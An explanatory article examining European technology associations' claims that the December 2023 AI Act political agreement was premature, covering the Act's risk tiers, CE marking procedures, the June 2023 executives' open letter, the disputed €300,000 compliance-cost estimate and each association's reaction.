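# European tech industry criticism that the AI Act deal was premature

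## The AI Act, the December 2023 deal and the associations that criticised it

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Late on 8 December 2023, negotiators for the European Parliament and for the Council, where the member states' governments sit, reached a provisional political agreement on its main content. Within days, several technology associations called the deal premature. Their complaints were partly about what the law required and partly about timing: that lawmakers knew too little about the technology to regulate it yet, that the agreed text was unfinished, and that the rules on foundation models had come in too late. Foundation models, which the final law calls "general-purpose AI models", are large models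 that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as the GPT-4 behind ChatGPT.

### How the Act sorts uses of AI

Under the Act's risk-based approach, the duties for most AI depend on what the system is for and grow with the danger of that use. A program that sorts job applications carries a long list of duties, even if it is technically similar to a spam filter, which carries none.

The European Commission's press release on the deal, *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans some uses, including social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. It sets strict conditions for high-risk uses, such as medical devices, parts of the water, gas and electricity networks, and software for recruiting staff or deciding who gets into a school. For chatbots and deepfakes, it mainly requires that people be told they are talking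 to a machine or looking at generated content. Everything else counts as minimal risk, a group the Commission estimated at 85% of AI systems when it was preparing the proposal. That estimate predates ChatGPT and does not weight systems by their importance in the market.

Most of the Act's cost to business lies in the high-risk level, and a system can get there by two routes, which Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, set out in detail. One route runs through existing product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product (a lift or a toy, say), or is itself such a product, and if the product law already requires an outside check. The other route is a list, Annex III, which names sensitive uses in eight areas:

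- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential public and private services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Most custom-made medical devices need no outside check under the medical device rules, so AI inside them is not classed as high-risk through the product route, even where a failure could kill someone. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's accreditation body, consider this a design flaw.

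A system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name, makes that judgement itself. However, Clifford Chance's *The EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a law firm's briefing written ten days after the deal, notes that a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

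The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, use data of adequate quality, keep logs, write detailed documentation and instructions, make human oversight possible, and reach a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Some organisations that use such systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them.

### How a high-risk system gets its CE marking

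A provider uses the CE marking to declare that a product meets EU requirements. The marking already appears on toys and phone chargers, and the Act extends it to high-risk AI, such as software for ranking job applicants.

1. The company establishes that its system is high-risk. Employment is on the Annex III list, and ranking applicants by their personal characteristics is profiling, so the exit is closed.
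2. It builds the system to the requirements, writes the technical documentation and sets up a quality management system, a set of written procedures for design, testing and fixing faults.
3. It carries out the conformity assessment. For this software the procedure is internal control, and Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) reproduces the steps. The company checks its quality management system against the law, checks the documentation against the high-risk requirements, and checks that its actual development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.
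4. It draws up an EU declaration of conformity and enters the system in an EU database. Securiti's *Article 16*, a compliance vendor's summary, lists both among the provider's duties.
5. It affixes the mark. Under *Article 48*, in the European Commission's edition, software that customers receive digitally can carry a digital mark, provided that they can easily reach it through the interface or a machine-readable code.

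The software can then go on sale. If the company later modifies it substantially, it must be assessed again. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the company planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

No outsider examines the software at any point before it reaches the market. That holds for seven of the eight areas on the list, under *Article 43*, as the European Commission publishes it. Biometrics is the exception. There the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, or common specifications that the Commission issues in their place. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent testing or certification organisation that a national authority has approved for the job. The notified body examines both the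 quality management system and the technical documentation, and its identification number goes next to the CE marking. (Where police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes this role.)

AI in regulated products is assessed under the procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added. If diagnostic software already needs a notified body's assessment as a medical device, that assessment also covers the AI. Some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside check if they have fully applied harmonised standards. Under the AI Act, they keep that option only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

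Much of this system therefore depends on standards, which did not exist for the AI Act in December 2023. Their delay became a main reason for the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

### The timetable and the elections

The Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council settled its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Parliament followed on 14 June 2023 (Radel-Cormann, 2024, *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*). The three institutions could then begin trilogues, the closed negotiations in which they settle the text of a law.

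The fifth and last trilogue opened on Wednesday 6 December 2023 and ended late on Friday 8 December. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, put its length at 37 hours in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023). He also acknowledged that consumer applications of large models did not exist when he took office in 2019, and said that the institutions had adjusted the proposal as they went. Some parts of the law had therefore been discussed for much longer than others. The high-risk rules had been under public discussion for more than two and a half years. The Council and then the Parliament had added provisions on general-purpose AI during that time, but according to Clifford Chance, the tiered scheme for foundation models that the negotiators adopted had become prominent only in the weeks before the deal.

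No law required an agreement that week, but the European elections of June 2024 put pressure on the negotiators. Bird & Bird's *Political agreement on the AI Act*, another law firm's note, describes "incredible political pressure" to finish before them. After a political agreement, officials still have to write out the details, national representatives and parliamentary committees have to approve them, lawyers and translators have to revise the text, and Parliament and the Council have to adopt it formally. The outgoing Parliament would hold its last sitting in April 2024. The new Parliament would decide which unfinished files to take up again, and it might have sent different negotiators for this one. Spain, which was chairing the Council's side of the talks, would also hand over to Belgium at the end of December.

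The Next Web's *Inside the EU's tentative deal on world-first AI regulation* (2023) reported that failure to reach a deal would have delayed the law until the next year and possibly until after the European elections. Meyer (2023), in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, thought the law might have failed in the pre-election chaos. Delay would also have given France, Germany and Italy, which had opposed binding rules on foundation models, more time to remove those rules. Supporters of the Act therefore had good reason to settle in December. A critic could reply that the approaching elections were a poor basis for judging whether the text was ready.

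### What the negotiators agreed

The deal sets two tiers of rules for foundation models. Every developer must draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a detailed summary of the content used for training, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Developers must also pass information to the companies that build products on their models. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, attack the models in tests to find weaknesses, report serious incidents to the Commission, protect the models against cyberattack and report on their energy efficiency.

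The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) describes this upper tier as models with capabilities "well above the average" that can spread risks to everything built on them. Under the cruder working test, a model would in principle fall into the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Clifford Chance noted that the AI Office, a new Commission unit that would supervise these models, could adjust this threshold, and that some governments reportedly still disputed it after the deal.

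Two features made the scheme less strict. Until harmonised standards appeared, developers of models with systemic risk could rely on codes of practice to show compliance, and industry, scientists and civil society groups would write those codes with the Commission. Meyer reported that fully open-source models would get lighter treatment than proprietary ones, though the exact terms were not yet public. The duties would still apply to the model itself, before anyone had chosen a use for it. Clifford Chance wrote that work on foundation models had "put a strain on this risk-based approach", and several industry critics took the point further.

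The fines have three ceilings, each a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Infringement | Fixed sum | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for a banned purpose | €35 million | 7% |
| Breaching other duties | €15 million | 3% |
| Supplying incorrect information | €7.5 million | 1.5% |

The top ceiling on fines is €700 million for a group with €10 billion in turnover. A start-up with €40 million in turnover would be subject to the fixed sum, which is equal to most of its annual revenue. The deal therefore promised lower caps for small companies and start-ups.

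Most of the Act would apply two years after it entered into force, but the bans would apply after six months and the rules on foundation models after twelve.

On the night of 8 December, the negotiators agreed on these points but did not have a finished legal text. The Council of the EU acknowledged that technical work would continue "in the coming weeks to finalise the details". Ten days later, Clifford Chance was still warning its clients that no complete and reliable version existed. Bird & Bird expected technical meetings to run into January, and the Council added the compromise text to its press release on 2 February 2024, eight weeks after the deal. Anyone outside the talks who judged the deal in the first days was relying on press releases, press conferences and leaks.

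### Four associations

By its own count, France Digitale represented 1,800 start-ups and 200 funds that invest in start-ups (France Digitale, 2025). Its co-chairs at the time were Frédéric Mazzella, founder of the ride-sharing company BlaBlaCar, and Benoist Grossmann, head of the investment firm Eurazeo Investment Manager.

DigitalEurope is a Brussels federation of national trade associations and large companies. Through the national associations, it represents tens of thousands of businesses. Its corporate members include European manufacturers such as Siemens alongside the big US technology groups.

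CCIA Europe is the Brussels arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a Washington-based trade body. It has fewer members than the other three, but they are very large and include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, according to Meyer.

Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, has more than 2,000 member companies, from start-ups to multinationals. Its members include the German businesses of US companies such as Microsoft, and Bitkom itself belongs to DigitalEurope.

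"European industry" is a loose label for these critics, since three of the four associations have large American members. Two of them also overlap in membership, so their statements are not four independent judgements. Their members' interests may also differ. A duty to document a foundation model burdens the company that trains it but helps a start-up that builds on it. Some European start-ups were training such models themselves, including the French company Mistral, which raised €385 million at a valuation of about $2 billion in the same week as the deal.

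## The June 2023 open letter and the autumn campaign

Mistral's three founders had protested against the draft law five months before the deal. On 30 June 2023, sixteen days after the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position, they and 160 others, mostly heads of French and German companies, published *Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to the EU institutions. Nearly all of it concerns generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content. The letter contains an early version of the complaint that lawmakers knew too little to legislate.

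### The argument of the letter

The signatories argued that Parliament's version would regulate foundation models heavily, whatever their use, and impose disproportionate costs and liability risks on companies that build or use them. They warned that this would drive innovative companies abroad, lead investors to pull out of European AI, and open a "critical productivity gap" between Europe and the US. They argued that, because nobody yet knew much about the real risks, the law should state only broad principles, and an expert EU body should apply them and keep adapting the rules as the technology changed.

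The letter's signatories were right that the duties on foundation models did not depend on how the models were used. Article 28b of Parliament's text, reprinted in The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), covered every foundation model on the EU market, regardless of size, including open-source models and models built into other products. Stability AI, which develops open models, objects in *Grassroots innovation in open models* that a powerful new model and a small improvement to an old one would be treated the same.

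It is harder to judge whether the models would have been "heavily" regulated. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, check their training data for bias, test and document their models, run a quality management system and register the models in an EU database. But much of the wording was loose. For example, a model needed "appropriate levels" of safety and predictability, which no technical standard yet defined.

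The signatories gave no figures for the cost of compliance. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, published estimates in December 2023. For a model the size of GPT-4, it estimated that compliance would cost about €1 million, or 0.22% of an investment of €457 million. For a model trained with about a twentieth of the computing power, it estimated a cost of roughly €820,000, or 1.34% of the investment in that model.

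These percentages are informative about OpenAI and Google, but much less so about European start-ups. The Future Society knew of six companies with models in the range it studied, five American and one Chinese. Its investment figure for the smaller model also includes €41 million for staff, half of OpenAI's payroll in 2022. A start-up with thirty engineers would have a similar compliance bill and a far smaller budget. The estimate also excludes liability, the other half of the complaint. Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg interviewed in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’* (Shin, 2023), expected the same split between large and small firms. He said Google had "an armada of lawyers", while small firms might think twice about working in Europe.

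The prediction that companies would leave is weaker. The signatories named no company or investor that was preparing to go. Article 28b applied to models offered in the EU, so a developer that moved to California would have escaped it only by giving up its European customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had threatened in May to withdraw ChatGPT from Europe and then dropped the idea, according to a Reuters text that cur.at reposted. Investors had a better reason to hesitate, though the signatories did not mention it. An American start-up can grow at home before it has to comply with EU law, whereas a European one usually finds its first customers in Europe.

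Even if developers left, a productivity gap would not automatically follow. Carrefour can use an American model as well as a French one to make its supermarkets more productive, unless EU rules keep the American model out or discourage Carrefour from using it. The more direct consequence would be dependence on foreign suppliers, which also worried the signatories because they expected language models to replace search engines and shape European culture. The Act would not have created the gap either. The letter's subtitle refers to Europe's chance to "rejoin" the technological avant-garde, which implies that Europe was already behind before any part of the Act applied.

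The signatories wrote that little was known about the risks, business model and applications of generative AI, yet confidently predicted that countries with the strongest models would gain a "decisive competitive advantage". Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, telling Shin that people needed protection from harm while everyone was still learning.

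Uncertainty is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a statute that takes years to amend. But under broad principles, companies cannot know their duties until the expert body spells them out, and those duties may then change. Parliament's text already left a good deal to standards and benchmarks, so the two sides were closer on this point than the letter's tone suggests.

The signatories asked the institutions to "revise the latest version" of the Act and agree on proportionate legislation. They did not ask for a postponement, a pause or its withdrawal, and they did not complain of haste. They accepted an "undeniable need for proper regulation" and listed three "requirements that must be enforced": a duty of care in developing models, standard labels on AI-generated content, and safety tests before release. Krempl and Hahn, in *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*, told German readers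 that the signatories considered self-regulation sufficient for these requirements, but no such sentence appears in the letter.

The signatories seem to have objected to detailed rules in the statute, not to binding duties as such. The misreading is understandable because, immediately after listing the three requirements, they called it bureaucratic and ineffective to anchor the regulation of generative AI in law with "a rigid compliance logic". But further down, they wanted a "legally binding level playing field" with the US.

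### The signatories and the reply from Parliament

AP's *Executives urge Europe to rethink its world-leading AI rules* (2023) reports more than 150 signatories, and Reuters' *Draft EU artificial intelligence rules could hurt Europe* (2023) reports more than 160. Both are correct, since the published list has 163 names. Information Age's *EU AI Act met with claims of stifled innovation* is wrong to describe the signatories as "over 150 European companies", because some companies appear more than once and some signatories came from universities or associations.

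Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, and its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, both signed the letter. So did René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, Luca de Meo, then head of Renault, and Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, signed it too, but he had not signed a statement the month before in which Altman and hundreds of others warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Two of the associations that later criticised the deal had links to the letter. Maya Noël, the head of France Digitale, signed it, as did Achim Berg, a former president of Bitkom, and Ralf Wintergerst, who was Bitkom's president by the time of the deal.

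Nobody from Google, Microsoft or OpenAI signed the letter, and apart from Mistral's founders and LeCun, few signatories worked for a company known for building foundation models. Most ran businesses that would buy or adapt AI, such as supermarkets, brewers and makers of car parts. This makes it hard to dismiss the letter as the work of American technology groups, but it also means most signatories had no first-hand knowledge of what the rules on foundation models would cost. As customers, they also stood to gain from better documentation.

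Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, replied the same day. The Next Web's *European companies hate the EU’s new AI rules* (2023) quotes his view that the signatories had not read the text carefully and had reacted to "a few who have a vested interest". He added that their suggestions were already in the draft. The Commission also reacted angrily, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023).

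Tudorache had a point about the suggestions, since the draft did provide for standards written with industry. But Krempl and Hahn also quote him as describing a "light regulatory regime" that required transparency and "nothing else". That was wrong, since the duties in Article 28b went well beyond transparency. He also didn't answer the main complaint, that the duties applied regardless of how a model was used.

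### Start-up associations and three governments

Start-up associations had made a similar complaint before Parliament voted. In a joint paper dated 13 March, Adigital's *European startup and AI associations call for an AI Act* (2023), they asked lawmakers not to add provisions "for every new AI application that stirs up public attention", such as ChatGPT. They argued that the Commission's proposal already contained obligations for generative AI and that lawmakers should build on those.

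Their other three requests were about the rest of the Act:

- A system should count as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky. In the justice system, a search engine that finds old judgments for lawyers is much less dangerous than an assistant that suggests prison sentences to a judge.
- Sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, should be permanent and open to start-ups, and a company that passed should be presumed to comply with the Act.
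- A new AI Office should have to discuss the opinions of an advisory forum drawn from business, academia and civil society.

The associations were asking for amendments and thought they were making progress. In France Digitale's *For an AI Act promoting responsible AI Innovation in Europe*, a statement issued after Parliament's vote in June, they welcomed the progress made for start-ups and small companies. The head of France Digitale thus signed a stern warning about a text that her own association had partly praised.

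In a joint paper in November, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding obligations for foundation models in favour of codes of conduct, as Euractiv reported in *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). As The Decoder explained this "mandatory self-regulation", companies would choose whether to sign up, and the code would then bind them. Developers would also have to publish a model card, a standard description, for each foundation model. There would be no sanctions at first, and Agence Europe reported that later ones would apply only after repeated breaches.

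The governments also opposed splitting foundation models into two tiers. They feared that a code binding only the largest developers, most of them American, would make customers trust the smaller European ones less. This argument depends on customers valuing binding rules, which is curious because the governments wanted to spare their own developers from such rules.

The French, German and Italian plan was in one respect weaker than what the executives had asked for in June, which included a dedicated regulator and enforced safety tests. ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) quotes Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, accusing the three governments of bowing to the technology industry. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* goes further and treats the German economy minister's appeal to the risk-based approach as a Big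 Tech talking point. Lobbyists did use it, but the approach came from the Commission's 2021 proposal. The Future Society noted that some start-ups and small companies also opposed an exemption for foundation models, partly because unpredictable models cause problems for those who build on them.

The Brussels associations backed the governments. DigitalEurope's *Joint statement* (2023), dated 23 November, carries 33 signatures, most from the heads of national associations, including Bitkom's. The signatories supported limiting the rules on foundation models to transparency, asked lawmakers to remove overlaps with laws such as the one on medical devices, and warned against regulating new European developers "out of existence". The Next Web's *Europe’s IT sector worried AI Act ‘misses mark on tech neutrality’* (2023) describes a separate statement from groups including DOT Europe and CCIA Europe's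 parent association. These groups objected that labels such as "high impact" were based on what a model could do rather than how dangerous it was.

### The €300,000 estimate

Citing "the Commission's own data", DigitalEurope also said in its statement that a company with 50 employees could pay "well over €300,000" to put a single AI-enabled product on the market. This was the campaign's best-known figure, which the trade publication ITPro softened to "around €300,000" in *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”*.

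The number comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which consultants wrote for the Commission and which by its own legal notice reflects only their views. They started from figures that a Philips expert gave them for a 100-person company launching one medical device. They then treated half of most set-up and audit costs as fixed and scaled the other half with the number of staff. For a 50-person company without a quality management system, the first year works out like this:

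| Cost in the first year | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system, with training and paperwork | €63,300 | €123,300 |
| Outside audit of that system | €24,400 | €48,800 |
| Information security system | €22,500 | €22,500 |
| Outside audit of the security system | €24,400 | €24,400 |
| Documentation for the product | €7,500 | €22,500 |
| Outside review of the documentation | €2,300 | €5,600 |
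| Annual audit | €9,000 | €9,000 |
| One employee to oversee compliance | €62,400 | €62,400 |
| Total | about €216,000 | about €319,000 |

"Well over €300,000" is therefore generous even for the top of the range. If the company already has a quality management system, the range falls to €159,000 to €202,000. The calculation also assumes outside checks throughout, although most providers of systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses may assess themselves. Without the outside audits and reviews, the total in the table drops to €156,000 to €231,000.

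Some of the omissions lower the estimate instead. Renda and colleagues left out the cost of a delayed launch and of lawyers, who charged €250 to €1,600 an hour. They priced in-house work at €32 an hour, which most of the experts they consulted thought too low. Making the AI system itself meet the requirements would add about €29,000 on average. A company that started from nothing and needed a lot of legal advice could well spend more than €319,000, but DigitalEurope cited a different calculation.

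More important, only companies that provide a high-risk system bear these costs, a condition DigitalEurope left out when it wrote of "one single AI-enabled product". The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimates that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk and that the others would incur no compliance costs. For high-risk applications, the Commission expected compliance to cost up to 4–5% of the investment and verification another 2–5%. These figures are low partly because they exclude quality management systems. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that most companies making AI already had one. Renda and colleagues thought small companies were less likely to have one, so the Commission's figures are probably too low for a young software company.

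Renda's team had objected to an earlier use of their work. In 2021, Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* announced a report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that put the cost to a typical small or mid-sized company at up to €400,000. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from CEPS, the research institute that led the study, calls the think tank's figures "grossly exaggerated". The €31 billion estimate was based on treating all AI spending as high-risk and ignoring what companies do anyway. The €400,000 was probably the highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance, for a company with no quality management system. CEPS accepted that these were "relevant costs, especially for SMEs", and that reasonable people could argue for higher or lower estimates.

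The correction had little effect. Voss (2022), a German conservative member of the European Parliament, turned the think tank's upper limit into a minimum by writing that a quality management system cost "at least" €400,000. From this he calculated that an average small company would lose 40% of its profit. DigitalEurope eventually restored the missing condition in its *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), which gives €319,000 as the upper limit for a small company developing a high-risk system. But a day later, in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, DigitalEurope's director general, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), used €320,000 as the lower limit for a 50-person company in sectors such as machinery and medical devices. Most established medical device makers have a quality management system, so the range of €159,000 to €202,000 would suit them better.

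In November 2023, DigitalEurope used the cost estimate by Renda and colleagues to support lighter rules for foundation models. The estimate was irrelevant to that argument because it covered the high-risk rules, in a study finished a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. Dropping every duty on foundation models would not have reduced the compliance costs of a 50-person company with a high-risk product. If that company built on someone else's model, its costs might even have risen, because it would have had to find out for itself what the developer no longer had to document.

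## What the associations said about the deal in December 2023

On the night of the deal, DigitalEurope repeated the €300,000 figure, but its main complaint, in *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023), was about foundation models. Bonefeld-Dahl said DigitalEurope had supported a law based on the uses of AI, and that "the last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models has turned this on its head". She also expected companies to spend money on lawyers instead of AI engineers, and worried most about small software companies with no experience of product legislation. That worry was reasonable, but last-minute changes didn't cause it, since the high-risk rules had been public since April 2021.

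CCIA Europe criticised the haste of the negotiations in *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023), published the next day. Its head, Daniel Friedlaender, said that "speed seems to have prevailed over quality", and the association regretted that negotiators had not discussed many critical parts in depth. It also objected to the duties on developers of "cutting-edge technologies" and to strict requirements for "certain low-risk AI systems", which it did not name. It thought the rules could drive companies and talent out of Europe. The association made these judgements of the "final text" confidently, although it also complained that details were missing.

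Bitkom (2023) dismissed the deal as a political "shop-window success" at the expense of business and society. Its managing director, Bernhard Rohleder, liked the codes of practice but said they would cover only a small part of the requirements, while the law itself would rigidly fix the rest. This is only partly right, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, for example, leaves most of the practical detail to codes and standards. Rohleder also feared that the law would not keep up with the technology, and thought the negotiations had already shown how hard it would be to amend. He objected to putting so many of the rules in the law, but he did not want a delay and wanted companies to have legal certainty quickly.

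France Digitale had asked the EU to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology. CryptoPolitan's *Europe's AI Act Stirs Mixed Reaction from Tech Companies* quotes it as saying that the result "amounts to regulating mathematics, which doesn't make much sense". It also objected, again on grounds other than timing, that high-risk systems would need a CE marking, which it considered slow and costly to get.

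Four more critics had commented by 11 December. BusinessEurope (2023), the confederation of national business federations, made the most direct European complaint about speed, calling it "worrying" that negotiators had rushed such a complex law. DOT Europe (2023), which represents internet companies, urged policymakers not to neglect technical discussions "for the sake of speed". In *Startups concerned about last-minute requirements on GPAI models agreed in AI trilogues* (2023), Allied for Startups, a worldwide network of start-up associations, objected to late additions to the law. ITIF, a US think tank, thought the EU should not have legislated yet.

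| Critic | Complaint about timing | What it praised |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA Europe | Text unfinished, deal too quick | Developers can show that a system is not high-risk |
| DigitalEurope | Rules on foundation models came too late | The Act could help the uptake of AI "if done right" |
| Bitkom | None | A chance to lead in responsible AI, if implementation is unbureaucratic |
| France Digitale | None | Nothing in the quoted remarks |
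| BusinessEurope | Deal rushed, many questions open | The deal is "a positive step" towards a needed rulebook |
| DOT Europe | Pressure to finish could crowd out technical work | Progress on a law with important objectives |
| Allied for Startups | Rules on foundation models came too late | A single EU framework and regulatory sandboxes |
| ITIF | Lawmakers knew too little | Nothing in its comment |

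### An unfinished text

Associations on both sides reacted at once, and nobody disputed that the text was unfinished. MLex's *European Tech Alliance voices support for EU AI Act trilogue agreement* (2023) records that the alliance, a group of technology companies founded in Europe, praised the deal at 1:47 a.m. Brussels time on 9 December. DOT Europe's criticism is dated 7 December, a day before the negotiators finished, so either the date is wrong or the association wrote it in advance. In Reuters' round-up *EU clinches deal on landmark AI Act* (2023), the technology lawyer Fritz-Ulli Pieper said that no one knew what the final wording would look like. He, BusinessEurope and the digital-rights group EDRi all warned that the devil would be in the detail.

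The charge that negotiators had not discussed the law properly is more serious. Social Europe's *The AI Act* counts 21 critical open issues in 36 hours of talks, or less than two hours for each. But this was the fifth trilogue, and the negotiators knew the issues well. They had already made a breakthrough by mid-November on how to classify high-risk systems, according to DIHK (2023), a paper from the German chambers of commerce. A Commission official quoted in Electron Libre's *Artificial intelligence regulation (almost) adopted* said the agreement had taken so long because of Parliament's new provisions on general-purpose AI and the use of AI by law enforcement. Most of the duties on ordinary high-risk products, which would affect far more companies, do not seem to have been drawn up in those three days.

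In December, the critics could not show that haste had damaged the law, because they did not yet have its articles to examine. They could reasonably say that companies would have to wait to learn their duties, and BusinessEurope feared that this uncertainty would hold back investment. But more negotiating time would have prolonged that uncertainty, and the German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act* points out that there was no time for another trilogue before the end of the year.

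### The "last-minute" rules on foundation models

"Last-minute" is the wrong description of the decision to regulate foundation models at all. Article 4b of the Council's December 2022 position covered general-purpose AI, focusing on high-risk uses and exempting providers that ruled them out. Parliament's June 2023 position included Article 28b on foundation models. The German chambers criticised Article 28b in July, and DigitalEurope campaigned for lighter rules in November. According to Clifford Chance, the negotiators built on both positions, but more on Parliament's.

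The complaint that the deal was premature does fit the two tiers for AI models. In its paper of 15 November, DIHK described the tiers as a new proposal from the Council and judged them "nicht ausgereift", or not mature, mainly because the criteria for separating them were unclear. Many companies had told the chambers that computing power was an inadequate criterion. The chambers also saw an incentive to build weaker models to stay below the threshold. The deal reached three weeks later included a two-tier scheme with a computing threshold.

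But this late change to two tiers made the rules lighter for most developers, because Article 28b had no lighter tier for smaller models. European AI Forum's *EAIF welcomes Landmark Agreement on AI Act* (2023), a statement from a federation of national AI associations, notes that the result was softer in some respects than Parliament's position. DigitalEurope had backed the French, German and Italian plan for self-regulation instead, but that plan was no older than the two tiers.

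A group including DOT Europe and CCIA Europe's parent association had made a more precise complaint in a joint statement in late November, arguing that late additions on copyright would be made without an impact assessment or consultation. A similar point applies to the duties on foundation models, since the Commission's 2021 impact assessment could not have estimated the cost of Parliament's later rules. Allied for Startups called the copyright duties unworkable for start-ups but did not explain why or estimate the expense.

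Cattan writes on the website of France's national digital council that the technology arrived at the last minute. With less than a year of the Commission's mandate left, he writes, the aim was to keep most of the regulation and make only marginal changes. This explains why the EU added a separate set of rules for models to a law about how AI is used, though the combination is still untidy.

### Too little known to legislate

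Only ITIF plainly called for a pause. Its vice president, Daniel Castro, told Reuters that lawmakers "should have hit pause on any legislation" until they better understood what they were regulating. Meyer describes ITIF as funded by Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Google and Apple.

Castro argued that a badly conceived law is at least as likely to have unintended consequences as a badly conceived technology, and that the technology is usually easier to fix. Existing laws would still apply to AI during a pause. This is a decent argument for caution about foundation models, which had changed a lot in a year. But Castro's pause covered "any legislation", including rules for recruitment software and medical devices, whose uses and risks were familiar long before ChatGPT. Fixing recruitment software doesn't help an applicant it has already wrongly rejected. Existing law might help if the applicant can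 find out what happened, which is one reason to require logs and documentation.

He also advised the EU to reread the tale of the tortoise and the hare, which was an odd comparison because the law had already taken more than two and a half years to get this far. None of the European associations in the table took the same position. Bitkom came closest, since it worried that the law would not adapt to new technology, but it proposed using codes of practice more as the remedy.

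### "Regulating mathematics" and the CE marking

CCIA Europe, DigitalEurope, Bitkom, DOT Europe and Allied for Startups all complained that the deal regulates foundation models regardless of what people use them for. France Digitale made the same complaint most bluntly, in its remark about mathematics. The complaint is about the deal's content, so its validity doesn't depend on how long the negotiators took.

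The critics were right that this part of the deal departs from the risk-based approach, since the computing threshold counts arithmetic operations. But the duties apply to companies that supply models to others, and the European AI Forum expected research to be exempt. The stronger form of the complaint is that computing power is a poor indicator of danger. A small model that helps decide who gets a loan may do more harm than a large one that writes advertisements, although the high-risk rules would still apply to the lending system.

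The complaint about CE marking concerns the high-risk rules, not foundation models themselves. In seven of the eight areas on the Act's list, the provider assesses its own system and affixes the mark itself, although CE marking sounds like something an authority grants after an examination. Breton may have encouraged this misunderstanding in a statement of 18 June 2023, when he compared certification to approving a car model before it goes on the road. The comparison is reasonable for his example, software that interprets X-rays, because an outside body often has to check medical devices, but it is misleading for software that ranks job applicants.

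"Costly" is a fairer description than "slow". The estimates behind the €300,000 figure imply that a 50-person company with no quality management system would pay at least €156,000 in the first year, even without outside audits and reviews. That is a lot for a young start-up. The time needed depends mostly on the company's own preparation, unless it sells biometric systems or products that need a notified body. The lack of harmonised standards could still slow every company down, because each would have to work out for itself what counts as, for example, an adequate level of accuracy.

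### The associations that welcomed the deal

A week after the deal, the Euronews headline *'Potentially disastrous' for innovation* (2023) presented Friedlaender's phrase as the reaction of the "tech sector", though several European technology associations had reacted quite differently.

The European AI Forum, which represents more than 2,000 AI entrepreneurs through nine national associations, welcomed the deal as a step towards legal certainty and a common framework for developers and users. It was pleased that the negotiators had adopted several of its recommendations, including the research exemption, real-world testing of high-risk systems, and fines that take account of company size. It remained critical of the separate category for models with systemic risk. It also noted that the final text was not yet available, so its support was provisional.

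The forum's German member, the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), which had almost 400 member companies, gave similar reasons in *EU AI Act* (2023). Parts of the two statements nearly match, so they are not independent. The German association said more about the deal's weak points. It doubted that computing power was a good measure of risk, since developers were moving towards smaller models that needed less hardware. It preferred criteria such as the number of business users in the EU, but found the deal too vague about them. It also regretted that the negotiators had not committed the EU to funding AI research and development.

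The association's leaders had signed the open letter in June. Their support for the deal may have been consistent with the letter, which had asked for Parliament's text to be revised, because the deal was milder than that text in some respects. They also saw it as an advantage that the law could now pass before the European elections, while other associations deplored the haste caused by that deadline.

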